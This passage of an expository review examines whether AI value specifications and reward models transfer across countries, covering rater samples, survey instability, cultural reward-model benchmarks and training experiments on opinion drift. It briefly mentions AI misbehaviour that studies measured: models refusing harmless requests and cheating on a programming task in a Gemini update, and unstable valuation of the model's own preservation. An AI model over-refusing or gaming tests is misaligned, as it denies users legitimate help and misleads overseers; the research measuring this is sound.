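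The raters are still not a cross-section of their countries. They needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company wanted explanations it could check. A villager who speaks only Hindi could therefore have taken part in the representative survey but could not have contributed to the dataset. Of the Indian raters, 69% were men and about 82% had completed post-secondary education. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. A subset of 2,215 raters roughly matches the age and gender mix of each country's generative AI users and the ethnic mix of its population, but the researchers could not balance it by education.

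### OpenAI's 80% agreement

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a much more reassuring number. The company asked about 1,000 people to rank answers to prompts where the ideal behaviour may be a matter of opinion. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers to represent different realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o.

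OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes in response, postponed others and rejected some as unworkable or contrary to its principles.

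If the 80% figure counts pairs of answers, it is well above the 50% agreement expected by chance. It is also higher than the 73% agreement among raters in OpenAI's earlier project, though that project used different prompts and answers. But an average can hide differences between countries. If the American third agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the average would still be 80%.

The figure also partly reflects the model that applied the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the rules leave room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted them. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences GPT-5 had already learned from other raters. A different model applying the same rules might agree with people more or less often.

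The 80% and the 41% can both be correct because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted people whose overall preferences fell within the range of what models write by default. OpenAI counted judgements in which people and a model ranked supplied answers in the same order. A model can rank a supplied traditional answer first even if it would never have written it.

The topics differed too. Suppose someone always prefers the traditional answer, but only one comparison in five involves tradition. In the other four, they want what almost everyone wants, such as an honest answer instead of an invented one. They could disagree with the model about tradition every time, still agree with it in 80% of comparisons, and fall outside the region that Zhang and colleagues counted as covered.

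Zhang and colleagues also used representative national samples reading in local languages, while OpenAI used a smaller group of English readers, who are probably more familiar than others in their countries with the kind of text models learned from. An OpenAI agreement figure for each country, with people reading in their own language, would better show how well a specification transfers. CoVal, a later project, at least tests predictions on new participants.

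### How stable are a model's answers?

All of these comparisons assume that a model has fairly consistent leanings. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects what a question means, but both often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is the standard deviation of the differences between countries, so changing only the format of a survey could make a model appear closer to a different country.

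They also had models compare job cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also retested a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The original study had made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They conclude that the ranking depended heavily on the forced choice. This is a good reason not to call the ranking a deep bias, but the forced answers are still relevant. Someone who says they have no preference may still favor one option when they have to decide, and a model has to favor some view when it writes a single piece of advice about a marriage.

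Asking models to answer as people from a given country also worked badly. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Optimizing the prompts reduced this to about twice as far. As with the democracy question, a model may resemble one country more than another without closely resembling any. Khan and colleagues still warn against concluding that such surveys are fundamentally invalid.

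More recent work helps to separate what these surveys measure well from what they measure badly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese project. They repeated each question and reworded the instructions 30 ways, then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

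noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

In 49 of the 117 combinations the researchers could measure, the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer that question at all, so the researchers could not place it on the map.

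Yet all ten models they could place fell in the self-expressive half, including four from China. Both findings can be true because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, which are small if the models all lean the same way. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 points from one wording to another, models differ by 0.4 points and two countries differ by 3. The ratio is 1.25, so the survey can't reliably distinguish the models, but it can still show which country they are closer to. The general tilt is therefore much better established than any model's exact position. But all the questions were in English, so the result may not hold for the Chinese models when they are asked in Chinese.

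In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had more success comparing models. They gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate courses of action, varied the topic and the role the model played, and tested 11 of the models in Russian as well as English. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. A company could use such a test to choose the more traditional of two models, but not to certify that either matches Russian opinion.

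Didenko and colleagues also cite a study of how well a model's questionnaire answers predict the values it expresses when it completes a situation in free text. The median correlation was 0.04, which is practically zero. This is a reason to prefer studying what models write for users, as Zhang and colleagues did, to polling models about their opinions.

### The same model in different jobs

Even in free text, the preferences a model expresses depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models made each choice either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has the more interesting culture.

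The writing task changed the results far more than rewording did. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of the comparisons between two tasks showed a significant difference, compared with 10% for rewordings and 5% for changes in randomness. All five models favoured richer countries more than usual when answering the bare question, and poorer countries more than usual when writing the video script. Researchers normally survey models with the bare question, so their surveys may find a stronger tilt towards rich countries than users would see in practice.

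In a second experiment, models chose between outcomes such as saving a life, receiving money and preventing a nuclear war. The models' broad ranking of these outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a life typically differed by a factor of almost two between tasks. Outcomes involving human lives or the model's own preservation were among the less stable.

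Some of this variation is desirable, since a good writer also writes differently in a newspaper and on Reddit. But a survey result therefore applies to the kind of task the researchers used. A developer who wants to know how a model advises people on family quarrels should test it on conversations about them.

### How current the evidence is

The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no comparable results for models released in late 2026. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It uses 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country. Three of the combinations pair English with Britain, Kenya and the United States, which can help separate the effect of country from that of language.

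Results for models from 2026 do not yet show a clear trend. Nguyen and Ahmad placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28 on the self-expression axis, much closer to the middle than the older GPT-4o at 3.66. But a change of tone shifted another model by at least as much as that difference. GPT-5.4 still heavily emphasized personal autonomy when advising users on marriage and family in the ten dilemmas described earlier.

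## Tests of reward models on new raters and cultures

A developer can test transfer directly by training a reward model on one group's judgements and checking how well it predicts another group's. Most published tests do not do this. Some use new raters from the same pool, and others replace the raters with an answer key that a language model helped to write.

### New raters from the same pool

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early version of the test for their 2022 paper. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors in the left-out group 69.6% of the time.

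A loss of about 3 points suggests that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of individual raters. But all the contractors had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test could not reveal a quirk they shared.

A second check went slightly further by using contractors from the same vendors who were hired without the screening. They compared answers from the finished models with answers from GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, and favoured the newer models about as often as the original raters did. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, which people in almost any society would notice.

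### How accurate a reward model can be

An accuracy of 70% sounds poor, but raters disagree with one another, so no reward model can predict all of them. Suppose a share p of raters chooses the more popular answer in every comparison. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

A perfect reward model would always pick the answer most raters prefer, and would be wrong whenever a rater preferred the other one. The OpenAI contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If the majority was the same size on every comparison, a perfect model would be right about 84% of the time. But if the contractors were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, it would be right only 73% of the time. The reward models' accuracy of 72.4% was therefore anywhere from almost the best possible to 11 points below it.

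This ceiling can differ between societies. If source raters split 80 to 20 and target raters split 65 to 35 in favour of the same answers, a perfect reward model's accuracy drops from 80% to 65% even though the two majorities agree. A drop in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a specification has failed to transfer.

Some ratings may also not reflect settled preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were harmless noise, removing these raters should have changed fewer verdicts.

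### CoVal: criteria written by one crowd and tested on another

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, tested written criteria instead of a trained reward model. Its participants came from the company's collective alignment study. For each prompt, they rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The researchers also made a short list of up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. An answer scores higher the more criteria it meets, and the full list gives more weight to criteria that people felt strongly about.

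For 140 of the prompts, a model then rewrote the most popular answer twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once simply to be clearer and more helpful. A group of 685 original participants and a group of 297 new people from 31 countries ranked the three versions. In both groups, the higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of comparisons.

The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, in about 75% of pairs. Both figures would fit if, for example, 70% of people sided with the majority on every pair. A scoring method that picks the majority's answer in 75% of pairs would then match 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of individual choices. Even a method that always picked the majority's answer would match only 70%.

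This is good evidence that the criteria transfer to new people. They predicted strangers' choices about as well as the choices of the people who wrote them, and two of the three answers to each prompt were new to both groups. But the prompts were not new, so the result does not show how a reward model would handle unfamiliar questions. The new group also averaged fewer than ten people per country, and the published result pools them, so it would barely change if the criteria failed completely in two or three countries.

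Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes one criterion for providing relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short list includes neither, but it does include a criterion for covering the effects on gender equality.

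In another example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria on the short list is that the answer affirms same-sex relationships as morally and socially legitimate. If the parent believes otherwise, an answer that explains the family's beliefs as requested would lose points. Many people would defend that criterion, but the example shows that a specification can predict most people's choices and still favor one side when values conflict.

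### Reward models and raters in seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test between countries. The researchers tested two general reward models, one from the open-source project OpenAssistant and one from Tulu 3, on raters from seven countries in the PRISM dataset. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each country's raters and tested it on other people from that country. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each version predicted correctly.

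| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, locally trained | Tulu 3, general | Tulu 3, locally trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 55 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| South Africa | 64 | 62 | 63 | 61 |
| New Zealand | 57 | 63 | 62 | 66 |
| Australia | 60 | 60 | 66 | 65 |
| Mexico | 52 | 61 | 52 | 52 |
| Israel | 63 | 66 | 63 | 63 |
| Canada | 60 | 64 | 69 | 70 |
| Average | 59 | 62 | 63 | 63 |

Local training raised the average by 3.6 points for the OpenAssistant model but by only 0.3 for the Tulu 3 model. The general models were wrong about roughly 40% of comparisons. If national differences had caused most of those errors, local training should have helped more. Much of the error probably comes from disagreement within each country and weaknesses in the models.

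The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The study includes countries with just over 20 participants and sets aside 15% of them for testing, so some results may depend on three or four people. Both general models did little better than guessing in Mexico, but that could reflect the tastes of a handful of people. The data are also entirely in English, which leaves out most Chileans and Mexicans.

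Another result suggests that the points on which a culture disagrees with a general model do not represent its preferences as a whole. Oh and colleagues trained some models only on comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general model. For Tulu 3, average accuracy fell to 39%, well below chance. Reversing all of the general model's choices would have scored about 37%, so the models had mostly learned to reverse those choices. This training discarded the preferences that the country's raters shared with people elsewhere, which were most of their preferences.

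Differences between groups within a country can also be consistent across reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned the scores of seven reward models into probabilities and compared them with the poll answers of 60 American social groups. The models differed greatly in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education.

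This result is surprising because other studies often find that language models lean towards secular and liberal views. The method may partly explain it. If a reward model's scores are all close together, they produce nearly even probabilities, which resemble the answers of any divided group, whatever opinions the model favours.

### Cultural tests with an answer key

Finding raters in many countries is expensive, so other researchers decide in advance which answer suits a culture and check whether reward models pick it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind Community Alignment) introduced CARB, a benchmark built this way. Its 8,576 questions cover ten cultures, each paired with a language, and four subjects: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use. The reward model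 must pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

The best model, a large Qwen model acting as a judge, scored 76.5%, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%. Models that write out a judgement took seven of the top ten places. The other three were classifiers, the conventional kind of reward model, which output only a number, and the best of them scored 73.0%. All the leading models did well on safety. Values were the hardest subject, and results on them varied most between cultures.

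These scores don't measure agreement with local people. The researchers had strong models produce the right answers from reference material about the culture in question and the wrong answers from material about a different culture. Three annotators checked 200 questions per culture and agreed with the answer key more than 80% of the time, but nobody asked a cross-section of Thais or Egyptians which answer they would want. A reward model can learn that a society values obedience in children and still give a higher score to advice that encourages independence.

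CARB scores do help predict the results of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, then gave the copies other cultural tests. The reward models' CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on an older benchmark of translated general English questions explained less than 10%. A developer who checks a reward model only on translated questions may learn little about how it will perform on cultural ones.

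The researchers also translated answers into ten languages while leaving the question in its original language. Ideally, the score would depend on the answer's content, but it often changed with the language. One leading classifier was fairly consistent when the question was in Chinese, while two others gave higher scores to answers in English. Some change is reasonable, since a person who asks in Thai has good reason to mark down a reply in Russian, but a bonus for English is harder to defend.

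In a related experiment, the researchers altered answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. The best reward models' scores changed most when the cultural content changed. Weaker models' scores changed more in response to rewording, a change of language or the removal of an explicit label such as the culture's name. The weaker models have a measurement mismatch because they treat surface features as signs of cultural fit.

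Results can also vary greatly by type of text. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports tests of seven reward models on English and Chinese writing. In Chinese, one classifier judged 18.2% of poetry comparisons correctly but 61.5% of role-play comparisons, a gap that a single average for Chinese would have hidden.

### Norms that nobody mentions

Users seldom name the custom that matters to their question. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios in which the model has to identify it. In one, someone at a German workplace receives a farewell present from colleagues and, according to the norm the researchers used, should open it in front of them. General reward models gave a higher score to an answer that recommended thanking the group warmly and opening the present later in private, which is polite and would be right in some other countries.

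The researchers collected 1,629 norms from existing datasets and used AI models to turn them into 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, keeping 222 scenarios for testing. A language model wrote 8 or 16 answers to each test scenario, and a reward model picked one. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm, graded the chosen answer from 1 to 5. Its grades agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

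Answers picked at random from sets of 16 received an average grade of 3.60. The answers picked by the best general reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 3.83. Those picked by a 4-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers had trained on cultural scenarios averaged 3.92. So general reward models carry some information about unfamiliar norms, and specialized training adds a little more.

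On a second benchmark, CultureForest, all seven general reward models did slightly worse than random choice. They also did worse when choosing among 16 answers than among 8, which suggests they were rewarding something that conflicts mildly with the norms. The culturally trained model again beat random choice, by about 3 points out of 100.

The second result is better evidence for the specialized model than the first. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the researchers' own test and was also the source of the training data, so the reward model may have partly learned to match its judgments. CultureForest has its own grading method. Both benchmarks still treat each norm as a fact about a whole culture, so a German's preference for opening presents at home counts as a mistake.

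### Telling a reward model what the user values

A reward model that takes the user's values as an input could in principle suit societies whose majorities disagree. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial users. They took 18 combinations of values from World Values Survey respondents and paired each with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or wordy. GPT-4o wrote answers that differed in values, style or both. Six models then had to choose the answer that fitted each user, in a set of 165,888 comparisons.

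The best model was right about 75% of the time when it was given a full profile, with about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their style preferences. Accuracy rose above 99% when the profile included only the statements that mattered for the question. The 99% is partly a result of how the researchers built the test, because they kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under this easier condition. The drop to 75% is more informative, because it shows that the models had trouble finding a relevant value among many others even though they could apply it when someone pointed it out.

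All six models followed a user's style preferences more often than their values when the two favoured different answers and the prompt did not specify which should come first. The average gap was 33 percentage points. If a user has traditional values and likes a warm tone, a reward model with this tendency could score a warm message that recommends refusing the arranged match above a curt one that recommends talking to the uncle.

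Without a profile, the models favoured answers that treated God as unimportant and put less weight on national pride and respect for authority. A missing or misread profile would therefore affect secular users less, since they would often get a suitable answer anyway. But the users, their choices and the answers were all artificial, and the material was in English. The study shows that models often misread stated preferences, but it did not measure how satisfied real people would be.

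### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

All these accuracy figures count a wrong choice as a failure, even if the user would have been happy with it. Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, which let raters accept more than one answer, shows how often this might matter. Its participants, who came from Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous communities, judged three small commercial models' answers to questions drawn from Malaysian online discussions.

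In 44 of the 107 questions, no single answer had the most support, so a dataset that records one winner would have to break the tie. With one winner per question, the answers in first, second and third position won 57, 36 and 14 times, but a majority accepted them 79, 80 and 73 times. The first position's large lead in wins is what one would expect if ties went to whichever answer came first.

One answer explained a village proverb as a gentle cultural invitation rather than a personal insult. Two of the three raters accepted it, but it lost to an answer offering practical advice, which all three accepted. A reward model that preferred the explanation would be marked wrong, even though most raters accepted it.

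The study can't show how much Malaysians generally agree. For 23 questions, all three raters accepted at least two answers, but participants accepted answers so often that chance alone would produce about 20 such questions. The study's method would still be useful in a transfer test, because ordinary comparisons do not distinguish a reward model's choice that target raters find acceptable but second best from one they reject outright. The specification has transferred tolerably well in the first case but not in the second.

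### The missing comparison

A proper test of transfer needs at least two populations and four results. The figures in this table are invented.

| Raters used for training | Accuracy on American raters | Accuracy on Indian raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 70% | 62% |
| Indian | 66% | 64% |

The American-trained reward model scores 8 points lower on Indian raters than on American raters. A reward model trained on Indian raters scores 64% on them, only 2 points higher than the American-trained model. Training on the wrong country's raters therefore accounts for 2 of the 8 points, and the other 6 may come from harder prompts or more disagreement among Indian raters. Reporting only the top row would greatly overstate the mismatch.

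Almost no published studies appear to fill in such a table with representative raters from each country. Oh and colleagues report results comparable to the right-hand column, but they used small groups and a general model rather than one trained on data from a particular country. PRISM can't support much more, because it has few or no participants from some countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, reports that PRISM has nine participants from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. *CARE* (2025) describes preference data from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but most of those raters were international students, who may differ from people living in their home countries.

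Community Alignment has enough data for a larger attempt. *PALMs* (2026) describes training a separate model for each of the dataset's five countries, with between 92,348 and 192,696 preference pairs per country. Testing a reward model trained on each country's raters against raters from all five countries would give 25 results. The Community Alignment raters are not representative of their countries, but researchers could also use the representative survey in the same five countries. Its 60 prompts are too few to train a general reward model, but enough to test whether one trained on American raters predicts what a representative sample of Indians would choose.

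## Training experiments on whose opinions a model keeps

A finished model may agree with Americans because of its pretraining text, the example answers it was trained on or its raters' choices, and surveying the finished model can't distinguish these causes. Researchers can narrow down the cause by testing a model before and after each stage of training, or by training many copies that differ only in their data. Most of these experiments suggest that raters influence a model's opinions less than one might expect, because the model acquires many of its leanings before raters start comparing answers.

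### Nine models before and after training

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested nine small open models. Two were base models, Llama 2 from Meta and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. Developers had made the other seven from these, using SFT alone or SFT followed by preference training (RLHF or DPO). All nine are long out of date, but the comparison between training stages is still useful.

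One test used transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues. The models had to guess the word from what American, Indian and Nigerian players had said in English. The base models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on all three dialects, but most on American English. In one Mistral model, accuracy rose by 29 points for American players, 20 for Nigerian players and 15 for Indian players. After training, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 points. Preference training added little to the gap.

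Some of that growth was almost unavoidable, since models that are right 8% of the time can't be 17 points apart. SFT may have created the gap, or it may have taught the models to play the game and so exposed a weakness left by pretraining.

The models improved in most other languages, although their developers were mainly trying to build English assistants. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, no model became significantly worse in any language. On a harder test, in which models had to find the answer in a passage, the results depended on the SFT data. About 13% of the examples for the model Tülu 2 were not in English, apparently by accident, and it improved in six of the nine languages. Zephyr's data were 99.9% English, and it became significantly worse in six. All four fully trained models got worse in Bengali. Only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples in Tülu's data were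 in Bengali.

To measure the models' opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 poll questions that people in seven countries had answered. Training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2, for example, began 2.5 points closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones and ended 3.5 points closer to American ones. Its lean towards American over Jordanian answers grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points. Relative to Germany and Australia, the change was not significant.

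These shifts are small, and their cause is unclear because the developers had changed several things at once. American raters can't be the whole explanation, since three of the four fully trained models had learned their preferences from GPT-4's judgements instead of human ones.

### A biased reward model with little effect

One of the four, Starling, had a publicly available reward model, so Ryan and colleagues could examine it separately. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions of them.

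The 99.4% is the share of countries that ranked lower and doesn't show how much lower they ranked. Britain did best of the 19 countries compared with the polls, but its average position was about 68th out of 181, so the order must have varied a lot from question to question.

The researchers ranked the countries again by the probability each language model assigned to the same sentences. Surprisingly, Starling's ranking resembled those of other models built on Mistral and had little in common with that of the reward model used to train it.

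A reward model affects training only through the answers it scores. If no training prompt asks about the best flag, its bias about flags can't directly affect the language model, which keeps whatever it learned earlier. An audit of a reward model can therefore find a strong bias that users will never encounter, or miss one that they will. Replacing Starling's reward model with one that treated all countries equally would probably have left the language model's ranking much as it was.

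However, training can shift a model's leanings on topics outside the training data. In Parikh's study, brand preferences shifted during DPO although almost none of the comparisons involved those brands. A developer who wants to know what a trained model will say about other countries therefore has to test it.

### Example answers come first

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, which let them change one thing at a time. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies throughout training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic, and its classifications matched the researchers' in 92% of a sample of 100.

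The researchers compared two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by a model. Neither is meant to teach opinions, but on the topics in the study, 72% of the WildChat material was neutral and 67% of the Alpaca material was supportive. Models trained on each set shifted in the same direction as its answers. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, with almost all of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support by 15 points.

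Preference training on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues explain this by comparing the preferred and rejected answers, which usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. Raters therefore had little chance to express their values, as with the narrow range of candidate answers described earlier.

The change was sizable on some topics, although the researchers describe it as minimal or absent. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. On abortion, no method raised support by more than 11 points.

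To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, DPO raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO did not change it. This was probably because PPO penalizes drift from the SFT model, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. When the preferred answers opposed the leaning that SFT had created, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward them.

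There is some evidence that SFT is just as important in much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short research update from 2026, compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The released versions behaved very similarly to the others on measures such as how often they refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones or cheated on a programming task. This surprised the researchers, who do not claim that it holds for other companies' models. The tests measured safety behaviour, and training could affect opinions about family or religion differently.

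### Reward models start with leanings of their own

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how much of a base model's leanings survives in a reward model built from it. They ask a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and have the reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In earlier work, the team tested two reward models that the same developer had built with the same preference data. The one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest.

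The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 variations of the question. It used a list of words from psychology about agency, such as "success" and "capability", and about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Reward models built on Llama ranked the agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the communion words lower. The difference was one of emphasis, since even the Llama group's ten highest-ranked answers included more communion words than agency words on average.

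Those ten models came from several developers, so differences in training data could have contributed. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of models, one in each pair built on a small Llama and the other on a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. In the pair trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking.

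Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but both still differed from Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. Collecting even 100,000 comparisons would be a large undertaking in a small country.

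The experiment shows that the same raters can produce different reward models, depending on which model training starts from. The gap does not correspond to a difference between societies. Meta and Google are both American companies, and Qwen, which is Chinese, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. One Chinese model family can't show whether Chinese text was the reason. A high score for the word "Love" also doesn't prove that a reward model would score the respected-uncle answer above the calm refusal.

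*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, for answers that PRISM's raters had chosen and answers they had rejected. In a pretrained Llama model with one billion parameters, the two sets of activations were clearly different. In the version that had gone through SFT and preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent. If larger models behave the same way, developers might find it easier to train a reward model for an unfamiliar group of raters from a base model than from a finished chat model.

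### What training does with a majority

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American opinion polls to vary how many of the training examples reflected each side of a disagreement, which none of the studies above did. They chose multiple-choice questions on which the majority answer differed between Democrats and Republicans, between college graduates and people with no education beyond high school, or between evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

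For each pair, the researchers built 11 sets of training data, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on these sets. Every model began with SFT. Some then went through DPO, some through GRPO and some through both, in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above the average for that prompt.

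Half of the questions appeared in training, each reworded in 25 ways, and the researchers call these covered. The other half did not appear in any form. To measure a model's leaning, they counted the answers that matched each group:

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Training amplifies a majority if the model's agreement with that group is higher than the group's share of the data. When 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, for instance, Llama's agreement with Democrats on covered questions was 72% after SFT and 75% after SFT and DPO. When 70% gave the college graduates' answer, agreement with graduates was 97% after SFT and DPO.

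The table shows the average amplification, in percentage points, across the three models and three pairs of groups. It leaves out the balanced and unanimous data.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

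In these mixtures the majority supplied 75% of the answers on average, so amplification could not exceed 25 points. After SFT alone, when a model's answer to a covered question matched either group, it matched the majority about 90% of the time. On uncovered questions the models still leaned towards the majority, but less than the data did, so amplification was negative. A society's opinions on one set of topics therefore carried over to others in a weakened form.

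Part of the amplification arises because the study records only the option a model finds most probable, so a model that gives an option a probability of 60% counts as choosing it every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification was smaller for every path, especially SFT, but did not disappear. It also remained when they added five times as many general-knowledge examples to the SFT data, and when they started from models that developers had already trained as assistants.

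In a second version of the experiment, models learned to write out their reasons before choosing an option, which made a large difference. Their agreement with each group then roughly matched that group's share of the data, with little or no amplification. Many current models reason before they answer, so the results for direct answers may overstate the amplification their users would see. But a model that reflects its data proportionally still leans towards the group that supplied most of it.

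As a check, the researchers reversed the order of the options, so that "agree", for example, moved from option 1 to the last option. In most cases the effect of training reversed as well. The models had apparently learned to give a certain number more than to express a certain opinion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training treats a majority than about how models acquire convictions. Bhatia and colleagues studied written answers, which avoid this problem, and they also found that DPO strongly reinforced a stance that SFT had already established.

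### Why balanced comparisons can leave a leaning in place

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove political leanings. They used SFT to create 11 versions of Llama, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that almost always did. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all 11 versions to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started.

The mathematics of the two methods explains the difference. SFT trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its examples, so balanced examples pull it towards an even split from any starting point. DPO adjusts the odds that the model already has. In theory it follows the same formula as RLHF. The earlier examples assumed an SFT model that gave both answers equally often, so the starting odds were 1. For other starting odds, if a share q of comparisons favours an answer and β is again the penalty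 for drift:

odds after = odds before × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

When q is 50%, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose that after SFT, a model recommends the calm refusal nine times as often as the uncle answer. A developer then trains it on the choices of a new panel of raters, half of whom prefer each answer. In theory, the ratio stays at nine to one.

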